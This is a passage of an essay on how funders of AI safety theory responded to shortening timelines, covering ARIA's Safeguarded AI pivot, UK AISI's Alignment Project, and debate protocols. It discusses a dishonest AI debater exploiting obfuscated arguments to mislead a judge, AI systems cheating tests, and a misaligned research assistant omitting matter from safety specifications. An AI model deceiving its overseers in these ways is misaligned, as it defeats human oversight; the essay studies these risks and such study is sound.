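A test from November 2026 gives Dickson some support. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had language models turn descriptions of games and other situations into formal world models. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The language models tended to invent structure for games and to leave things out of open-ended situations. A missing stakeholder or an invented option changes the safety calculation, so even a perfect planner can't correct for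 it.

The test was small, used the strict standard of an exact match, and counted first attempts that no expert had corrected. Ammann's plan always included human auditors. Still, the test suggests that faster progress in AI proofs does not bring equal progress in models, and the auditors may have a lot to correct.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the objection more general. An engineer who adds detail to a model must then show that the more detailed model matches the world, so formal methods can narrow the gap between model and world but not prove that it has closed. The exception is when people have explicitly limited both what they want and which part of the world counts. Some software comes close to this, which helps explain where ARIA's programme went next.

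### A plan that needed an international agreement

Dalrymple's thesis is unusually explicit about how slow research could matter. He argued that the leading AI powers would agree to restrict superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees only if the research needed to make such AI safe took less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He thought people expected about 30 years and 3%. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would make cooperation rational in his model.

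So the plan depended on governments and companies agreeing to hold AI back for a decade or more while researchers finished their work. A funder who expected powerful AI in 2030 could still support it if such an agreement seemed possible. The plan resembles MIRI's later hope for a halt, except that Dalrymple wanted the mathematics to help bring about that agreement.

Because these conditions were written down, the programme was closer to a planned bet than most private grants for theory were. Anyone could later check whether the 15 years were still available, or whether governments were moving towards an agreement. But Dalrymple gave no probability for such an agreement, and the thesis justified the work mainly on the grounds that very little research of any kind was aiming at quantitative guarantees.

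### How ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part

The competition for the £18 million had two phases. In the first, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In autumn 2025, shortly before applications for the second phase closed, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, he said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now thought AI companies would produce many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help. A dedicated team would therefore add much less than he had expected when he designed the programme.

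Even so, Dalrymple was going ahead with the selection. He said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon it so late. When he mentioned his doubts to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the latter asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed once he realised this was a real option. They called the chief executive, who agreed too.

This is the clearest direct evidence of procedural inertia in the history of these programmes. Dalrymple had already lost confidence in the spending, but he carried on because the process had a next step. In his interview, he gave no hint that he was reluctant to waste past work or wanted to defend his own design. A single question was enough to persuade him to stop, although Staw's experiment would suggest that the person who chose a project is the hardest to persuade to drop it.

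Someone senior who was not running the competition asked the question, and approval took one more call. Few funders can act so quickly. A committee that met every quarter might well have missed the deadline. The account comes from ARIA's own website and makes the agency look good, but it is easier to believe because Dalrymple admits that he had overlooked the option.

Inertia might have done little harm. If he had continued the selection and then rejected every applicant, ARIA would have lost some months and the applicants would have done some unnecessary work. But "more likely than not" could mean only slightly more than 50%, which would have left nearly an even chance of committing £18 million to something whose value he doubted.

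#### Why the money went to tools

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools part of the programme, which includes the most abstract mathematics. Dalrymple argued that if companies were going to build AI systems that could write proofs, those systems would lack a good language for stating models and a reliable way of checking results. He also hoped that companies would train their AI systems on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

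In this case, faster AI progress led a funder to put more money into mathematics, though not as a hedge against AI arriving late. Dalrymple wanted the programme to have an effect sooner because timelines were shorter, and he chose software partly because its feedback comes faster. He thought the mathematics had become more useful because capable AI systems would soon exist to use it.

### What happened to the original applications

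In 2024 ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects and planned a further £8.4 million for the best of them. The pilot teams were to work out what users needed and write the first models by hand. Besides the Oxford grid project, the pilots included one led by the start-up HASH, whose team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate.

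ARIA cancelled the second phase in early 2026. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, the pilots would continue to their scheduled end, and a few that had done exceptionally well might be extended. The original call had set that end at March 2026. Because the contracts were short and nearly over, honouring them is little evidence for or against inertia.

Under ARIA's original safety plan, the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models out of general use, and ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper can restrict only the AI systems behind it. If a model that can help with cyberattacks is openly available, a verified controller at a power company doesn't stop somebody else from using that model.

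### The second thesis

In the first half of 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, and had also founded Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), which supports theoretical research. Her appointment made continuity likely, and ARIA promised that the contracts, funding and objectives of the tools projects would not change.

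In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan in the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She gave two reasons for replacing the old one: AI had progressed faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient to powerful AI.

| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs are about | AI systems controlling physical processes | Mainly software that AI helps to write, with physical systems later |
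| Machine learning | £18M for one organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications | £5.4M for pilots, then £8.4M | £20M for cybersecurity |
| How it would reduce risk | An agreement to use AI only behind gatekeepers | Infrastructure that can withstand attack |

Ammann describes the work on tools as "long-horizon technical bets", although the programme runs only from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The mathematicians are looking for a single language that can describe software, physical motion and chance, including cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, on which programmers built SQL and most business databases. Other teams are designing ways for many AI agents to store, share and check proofs in parallel. Ammann expects the most important uses to come after ARIA's funding ends, when other people build on the tools.

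A programme of three and a half years is short for agent foundations research, and some of the researchers' contracts may have been shorter. But a fixed contract gives mathematicians some protection when forecasts change within months, as they did in 2025 and 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active in 2026 and seven had closed. One of the closed projects was Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, the closest to MIRI's old agenda. ARIA gives no reasons for the closures, and some or all of those projects may have reached the end of their contracts.

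#### The turn to cybersecurity

In 2024 ARIA excluded verified software from its applications call. It reasoned that the AI community already considered such work possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission was to change what people thought possible. ARIA's call of 20 May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for work on verified software.

AI had reduced the labour needed to verify software and made the threat more urgent, though there had been no sudden breakthrough in the mathematics. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA cited a benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. AI systems were also finding serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the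 OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Cybersecurity also avoids much of the difficulty with world models. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to make the software do something its designers did not intend. The program's code defines what it can do, so no one has to predict human behaviour, such as when people will charge their cars. ARIA deliberately left out other attacks, such as tricking an employee or measuring a chip's power use, and estimated that attacks through software alone cause 30 to 40% of the total damage.

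ARIA acknowledged that the specification could still be incomplete or fail to cover a real attack, so it planned to hire a separate team to attack everything the others built. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. The builders may find out within two months that a proof left something out, whereas an error in a theory of ideal agents might go unnoticed for years.

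ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams, starting on 1 September and finishing by the end of November 2027. After the first deadline on 1 July, it kept the call open and began reviewing applications every quarter. On the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it will announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It has also moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

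The £20 million makes it harder to tell how much the theorists gained. The 2024 plan allotted £31.8 million of the £59 million to machine learning and applications, leaving £27.2 million for tools, running costs and any reserve. If ARIA had added the full £18 million to the £27.2 million, and had also paid for the pilots and the cybersecurity call, the total would be £70.6 million. But ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million. Either the 2024 plan included about £12 million in reserve, or some of the £18 million went to cybersecurity. The tools part also pays for software and social science, so not all the money that stayed there went to long-horizon theory.

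### Did the safety aim survive?

The programme kept more of its mathematics than of its original aim. ARIA used to describe the goal as a gatekeeper that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Its current goal is to let large numbers of AI agents, now the main users of the tools, produce verified software and models.

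Before ARIA adopted this kind of work, Hatfield-Dodds was broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but said "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". A commenter on Ammann's 2025 reply similarly wrote that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Others disagreed, because a careful company's precautions do little good if a hostile state can steal its model. ARIA's call includes the software that runs AI models as a possible target, so some of the £20 million could help protect against theft.

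Ammann still describes her work as building the foundations for "independently verifiable claims about the behaviour of AI systems". Verified controllers for physical systems remain on the programme's list for later, but the end of 2027 is close and ARIA may not get to them. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027.

The programme has also come to depend more on other people's alignment research. Dalrymple began from the view that existing safety techniques were unreliable, even in combination, and intended the gatekeeper for the case where they failed. Ammann writes that AI agents' usefulness to the new programme depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can reject a false proof from a badly aligned AI, but it cannot detect whether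 that AI has left something important out of the specification.

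## 2023–2026: University theory and public research grants

Like ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British public body that paid for safety theory. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average project received about £450,000.

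The fund's first £15 million, worth roughly $20 million, was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the whole previous year.

Only part of the Alignment Project's funding went to theory. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research areas from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with cryptography, complexity theory and game theory, with learning theory in the middle and experiments at the end. Among the grant winners, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

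AISI's call in complexity theory, the study of what anyone can feasibly compute or check, was mostly about how a person could judge an argument between two AI systems that are both more capable than the person.

### How two debaters can help a weak judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped lying would be a losing strategy because the opponent could always expose the lie.

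Suppose the judge wants to know whether White can force a win from some chess position. A written proof would have to cover every reply Black could make, and nobody could read it all. But if two perfect players play the game out, the judge only has to know the rules and look at the final position. Irving and his colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who has only a reasonable amount of time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

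The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cross-examination. Alice claims to know the result of a long calculation and writes down the outcome of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so Bob has an error to point to. If every step is right, the judge will find no error wherever Bob points.

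For a calculation made of *m* simple logical steps, the judge reads at most

log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

The first term is the number of bits Bob needs to identify a step. The other three bits are the outcome of that step and its two inputs. The judge therefore has to read about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps, and about 33 for one with a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that if an efficient debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

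Bits are a poor measure of human effort, since a judge might need a week to understand a single step. More seriously, the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake.

### When nobody can find the mistake

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real AI systems. Beth Barnes described how in 2020, after the problem arose on its own in experiments. It is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

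Her standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and Bob has to choose which one to dispute. Alice then divides the range he chooses into ten again, and so on.

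Both debaters know that Alice is lying, but Bob can only show where the lie is by factoring the number. If he guesses, he has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row, a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance. The judge sees Bob fail to find a mistake and sides with Alice.

One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. This works, but the argument can be enormous, so the method loses most of debate's appeal.

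### Letting the honest side be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob, the estimator, give probabilities instead of finding the false part of Alice's claim. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. She then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue with that part until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. At each stage Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size, and loses points if she was wrong.

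Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten parts all being true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This rejects the whole claim without finding the mistake, and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. She could come out ahead on average only if she knew which part was false, and she would have to reveal the mistake to do so.

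The drawback for honest provers is that Bob can also cast small doubts on every part of a true argument, so the protocol works only for arguments that can withstand them. In the paper, a step is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three studies are right, and all three are. Overturning it takes two errors at once, which has a probability of at most 1.5ε, so ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needs all three studies to be right, a single error overturns it. The errors might never coincide, so the probability could reach 3ε, and ρ is 3. Mathematical proofs are usually like the second case. The paper suggests giving proofs to a proof checker and using debate for questions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

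Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* rounds after the opening claim:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all the parts and has a stable way of dividing the problem, then on nearly every question her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average score to *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more.

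With ρ = 1.5 and ten rounds, an honest Alice scores at least about 0.012. If she gives the right answer only half the time, her average is at most about 0.006 plus the margin, so the developers can tell from her score whether training has worked. The second result does not require stability, so a fragile argument may make an honest Alice lose the debate but will not help a dishonest one.

### What the theorem assumes

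The proof assumes that the judge's final answers are correct. If people make the same mistake repeatedly, a debater can learn to steer every argument towards it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the call for proposals in this area, lists such systematic errors among the open problems and states that every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way.

A suitable Bob also has to be obtainable in practice. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would produce him. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers, which can take exponential time to find. The bound on his size also grows quickly with the number of parts Alice uses, *q*, because it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

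Finally, the guarantee is about average performance, so a system that answers 99% of questions correctly could still be dangerous if it could choose which 1% to get wrong.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has a more basic objection to using theorems of this kind. They require a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave to an AISI workshop in October 2025, he asks whether that isn't "like, 90% of the problem". Prover-estimator debate partly avoids this by relying on human judgement instead of a formal definition, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the judge is right. Aaronson still hopes something will come of debate.

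The theorem's first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main proof was wrong. Three university researchers found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. One of them, Jiawei Li, works on a grant that Aaronson received from Coefficient Giving, and another has support from an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. AISI's call had asked whether the conditional-probability definition of stability was the right one, so the correction is an example of outside theorists solving a problem that the protocol's inventors had left open. It also shows that a safety argument can rest on a flawed proof for a year, even when specialists wrote the proof.

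### Old promises and fresh decisions

Only money awarded after forecasts shortened can show how a funder responded to them, and some of the university money was older than that.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, kept its funding mostly because the money had been promised earlier. Its best-known theory concerns machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. Open Philanthropy granted it about $5.6 million over five years in 2016, and about $11.4 million over another five in January 2021. By the second grant, some forecasters had shortened their timelines, but the timelines in surveys of AI researchers had not changed. That grant lasted until about the beginning of 2026, through the release of ChatGPT and the changes in forecasts that followed, so CHAI's survival over those years is weak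 evidence that anyone reconsidered it and decided in its favour.

The timing of the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is harder to interpret. The agency, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on learning systems whose safety could be established by proof or strong experimental evidence. The awards came a year after ChatGPT, but a public agency takes many months to plan such a programme, so the main decision may have come before ChatGPT's release.

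Aaronson's grant was clearly new. Good Ventures records $1.65 million over three years for research on AI safety and computational complexity, and Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* (2026) dates the award to May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* appeared. Open Philanthropy published no reason for the grant beyond its subject. In the same month it also supported experimental work, giving $2.59 million over three years for computing power at Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

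Aaronson's reasons are clearer. He had spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever and others argued that "we tried it and it worked" is not good enough when the concern is safety. In a comment on *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, the post announcing the grant, he wrote that theory could contribute something in several areas, though he expected it to play a smaller part than experiment. In the October talk he described recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", and said the fear was that methods known only to work in practice would stop working against a superintelligence. This argument for theory applies whether AI comes early or late.

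AISI gave a similar reason, writing that high assurance would require formal guarantees as well as observations. Its *Learning Theory* raises the concern that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. The Alignment Project also told researchers that it had deliberately chosen areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". That is a kind of hedge against the rest of the field being wrong about which methods work, but AISI did not connect it to the chance of AI arriving late. When applicants asked whether it preferred theory to experiments, or long-term to immediate benefits, AISI answered that it had no preference.

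Debate may also have been so prominent for a more personal reason. Irving, who helped invent it, was AISI's chief scientist, and the complexity call opened with ten questions about improving debate. Funders often back what their staff understand best. This would not be inertia, since the fund was new.

### How long the money lasts

| Recipient or programme | Awarded | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
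| CHAI | 2016 | $5.6M | 5 years |
| CHAI | 2021 | $11.4M | 5 years |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $10.9M | usually about 3 years |
| Aaronson's group | May 2025 | $1.65M | 3 years |
| Alignment Project | 2025–2026 | £27M | mostly 6 to 24 months |
| Multi-agent safety call | from autumn 2026 | up to $10M | 1 to 2 years |

The newer awards are shorter, but they come from different funders with different rules, so the table does not prove that anyone shortened grants because of the forecasts. Still, a funder that makes two-year grants can reconsider much sooner than one that makes five-year grants.

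Universities add further delays, both in hiring researchers and in training doctoral students. Aaronson already had two doctoral students when he announced the grant, and he hoped to hire a postdoctoral researcher by that August. But in December 2025, about 16 months into the 36-month grant, he was still advertising for doctoral students and postdocs to start in autumn 2026. The postdoc posts run for two years, until autumn 2028. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so a student who begins in 2026 will finish in 2031 or later, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

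A professor who admits a PhD student has in effect made a five-year commitment, and few would drop the student because AI timeline forecasts changed. These commitments keep research going when it falls out of favour. They also make universities slow to expand research that becomes popular, so a sudden rise in funding may produce few new theorists for several years.

Tenure secures a professor's salary, but it gives a line of research weaker protection because the professor can change subjects or leave. Aaronson could return to quantum computing full-time whenever he chose, and Daniel Murfet, one of the main researchers behind Timaeus's mathematics, gave up a tenured post to work on alignment outside a university. Funding can draw theorists toward AI safety or away from it. When Aaronson announced his grant, the National Science Foundation had just halved its graduate fellowships, and he was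 unsure whether he would get public money for quantum research. Other theorists in that position may find AI safety grants attractive even if they have no view on timelines.

The Alignment Project fits awkwardly with this academic calendar. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants pointed out that AISI wanted projects to start about two weeks after signing, which left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their plans. It would fund doctoral students while a project lasted but did not intend to cover a four-year doctorate. The grant would end if the lead researcher moved to another university.

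Such short grants would suit agent foundations badly. AISI's alignment team got around this by finding the gaps in an argument for safety, turning them into well-defined problems, and giving them to specialists who could work on them at the same time. The repaired debate theorem suggests that this sometimes works, but it depends on someone having already done the slow part. If nobody had invented the protocol, there would have been no definition of stability to correct.

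The 2026 multi-agent call favours short commitments most strongly. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and two other funders offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the call as urgent because these systems are becoming complex faster than safety research can keep up. Most of the call's four priority areas involve building test environments or monitoring agents, with some room for theory about how groups of agents behave.

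Even a two-year award may not be guaranteed in full. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones. It makes exceptions where a university must have several years' salary in hand before it can hire a postdoc. A university's hiring rules can therefore force a funder to commit for longer than it wanted, and an outsider who saw only the final grant might mistake the longer commitment for confidence in long timelines.

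### An institute that closed and a round that did not open

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff supplied the estimates for Cotton-Barratt's model, closed on 16 April 2024. Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and it was one of the first academic institutes to research the long-term risks of AI. MIRI's theorists left two months later, which can make both events look like responses to shorter timelines.

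The institute instead attributes its closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, so it could not replace the researchers who left over the following years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained. This is one side's account, but the order of events supports it, because the freeze began before most forecasts had shortened. A larger grant could not have kept the institute open. The same kind of university procedure that lets a doctoral student continue through five years of changing forecasts can also close a group that still has supporters.

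The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason, but forecasts alone are unlikely to explain this change either.

By then, AISI had lost the people who ran the fund. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit in California. He founded Resolution with others from AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people on alignment theory and experiments. The departures from AISI may be why the fund had no second round, but AISI has not confirmed this. The first-round projects do not depend on the staff who left, and the longest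 can continue until late 2027 or early 2028.

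## 2025–2026: The argument that AI will finish slow research

Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving founded after leaving AISI, wants AI systems to do much of its theoretical work. If they can, a programme that would take people twenty years could take less time, and a funder could support it while expecting powerful AI soon. Such a plan is a handoff to AI, in which humans begin a line of research and AI systems complete it. Vladimir Nesov's three-paragraph post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) made the general case for this approach in the same month that *AI 2027* appeared.

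### Manheim's defence of mathematics in 2023

David Manheim had defended mathematical safety work in mid-2023, after Yudkowsky said that timelines were too short for agent foundations to have much effect. Manheim pointed out that many people testing machine-learning systems were studying problems that theorists had identified years earlier. He added that governments might delay AI, which would give theorists more time. Even if developers aligned the first human-level systems, he argued, far stronger ones would follow. Laws and close supervision might keep the situation stable for a decade or two before then, but he did not expect those measures to control the stronger systems.

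Most of this work depends on having more time than the shortest forecasts allow, so it is closer to a hedge against those forecasts being wrong than to a plan for AI to finish the research. One commenter asked whether language models might soon speed up theoretical safety work. Manheim replied that they could help, but he did not expect them to help safety more than they helped developers build stronger AI. On that view, models good enough to do the research would be a net loss for safety.

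### Nesov's premises

Nesov's argument does not need the extra time. It has four premises:

1. For some period before AI becomes far stronger than people, AI systems will be able to do alignment research, alone or with human researchers.
2. How far they can take a line of research depends on how well people already understand it, because people have to choose what the systems work on and explain it to them.
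3. Researchers can improve that understanding in the years or months that remain, even if they have no hope of finishing the theory.
4. If nobody does so, people will have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to pursue.

If all four are true, even "hopelessly incomplete research agendas" are useful, because people can put them into prompts. If an AI system in 2028 could do ten years of human research in a month, a researcher could give it MIRI's description of the shutdown-button problem, along with the failed proposals and why they failed. Without that earlier work, the researcher could only ask for something like "a way to keep AI correctable", and would find it harder to tell whether the system had chosen a sensible version of the problem.

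Nesov thought the argument applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI monitoring may be useful soon, so work on them can be justified without a handoff to AI.

The same expectation about AI can support waiting. In 2013 Karnofsky told MIRI that people would do best to solve the hardest problems later, with help from advanced AI tools. If an AI system can do ten years' work in a month, a year of human work now saves it about three days. Nesov's argument therefore has to depend on early work changing what AI systems do, or how well people can judge what those systems do, rather than on the time saved.

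### Would anyone assign AI systems to this research?

In the most popular comment on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to have AI systems pursue a given theory. If an AI company's leaders don't respect a line of research, they are unlikely to devote computing power to it, and the human work will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should work much harder on becoming credible and on agreeing how their work would help. Jurkovic also recommended building good relations with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI researchers, and postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

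John Wentworth, whose research on natural abstractions stands to gain from a handoff, thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would make the decisions. He argued that no company stays far ahead for long, and that as long as one of them keeps selling access to a nearly leading model, outsiders can use it for whatever they like. In his view, theorists should therefore learn to use AIs well as researchers instead of trying to persuade executives.

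Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would still control the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they would spend more of that power on their own projects and sell less. Outside theorists might then work faster than before but still finish too late if dangerous AI also arrived sooner. Wentworth replied that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one needs to sell it. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back.

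Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave reasons why all the companies might stop selling at about the same time. A model that is very good at cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and a model that can run a business might earn more if its developer kept it. Ruthenis also thought a short delay could matter more as progress accelerated, until a 90-day delay left outsiders with a model as far behind the companies' own as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

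### Opportunity cost and motivated reasoning

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought short timelines made long-horizon research perhaps ten times less useful. Giving half a paper on decision theory to a future AI that does research is probably better than giving it nothing, but someone has to spend hours writing that half. If only months or a few years remain, those hours could instead go to monitoring existing models or to policy.

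Manheim had partly answered this in 2023. He argued that language-model safety was no longer so short of money that funders had to choose it over theory, and that many people suited to mathematical work were less suited to experiments on neural networks. This is a reasonable defence of a mathematician's choice of career, but a weaker argument for a funder, who can hire different people.

Segerie also asked how anyone knew that agent foundations was heading in the right direction. A flawed agenda could make future AI systems repeat its mistakes, so it might be better to give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. A defender could reply that a capable AI system would notice the flaws, but a system able to do that may also be able to find a better agenda unaided, in which case it would have little need for the human one.

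Finally, Segerie suspected motivated reasoning. People who have spent years on a theory look for reasons it still matters, and preparing work for future AI is one. Another commenter, Haiku, called the post "just cope". A convenient argument can still be right, so the suspicion is mainly a reason to check whether theorists who accept the argument work any differently.

### How a handoff differs from a hedge

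The earlier model of a hedge assumed that slow work helps only if AI arrives late. Nesov rejects that assumption. Let *p* again be the probability of a long timeline, *a* the leverage of slow work if AI comes late, and *b* the leverage of fast work if it comes early. Now let *c* be the leverage of slow work if AI comes early and AI systems take the work over. With the same logarithmic returns, the best share for slow work becomes

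*s* = (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the shares are:

| Chance of a long timeline | No handoff (*c* = 0) | Weak handoff (*c* = 0.1) | Strong handoff (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 43% |
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 9% | 33% |

If slow research is funded only as a hedge in case AI arrives late, its share of funding falls to zero as late arrival becomes impossible. The share stays above zero if AI can take over the research and finish it, because the slow work is then also useful if AI arrives early.

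Segerie's factor of ten roughly matches the middle column, so even this critic's discount would give theory 13% of the budget when the chance of a long timeline is 5%. The six agent foundations recipients got 4.9% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. But Segerie also doubted that theory had as much leverage as other work in the first place. If it had half as much in both long and short timelines, its share would be about 7%.

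The value of *c* will probably change as forecasts shorten. Researchers with five years left can clarify more than researchers with six months. A better AI system might also need less direction, which would lower *c*, or make better use of the direction it gets, which would raise *c*.

A funder hedging against late AI would pay people to develop a theory at their own pace, but one who believed in a handoff to AI researchers would want to fund clear definitions, records of failed attempts, people who can supervise the AI researchers, and computing power to run them.

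### Can people trust the assistant?

The most basic objection is that the AI doing the research may itself be misaligned. Haiku argued that AI systems were becoming harder to correct as they grew more powerful, and that safety research was already far behind. Kabir Kumar, another commenter, thought Nesov was assuming that an AI could be very good at alignment research without pursuing goals of its own. A commenter called TAG replied that current systems didn't pursue their own goals, so future ones could also lack them. This reply is less convincing now that developers sell systems that work as agents for long periods.

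The simple proof checker in ARIA's plan is a better answer for proofs, but it cannot check whether the definition of safety is right or whether the AI's list omits a promising approach. A dishonest assistant could do a lot of damage in either area without writing a false proof.

One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that if AI assistance is close, the most valuable human work is building a framework for verifying an approach and gathering evidence about whether the approach can succeed at all. On this view, people should keep for themselves the research whose results are hardest to judge, because they have less reason to trust an AI's good faith than a human colleague's.

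### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Nesov's first premise looks much stronger than it did in April 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just good at finding counterexamples.

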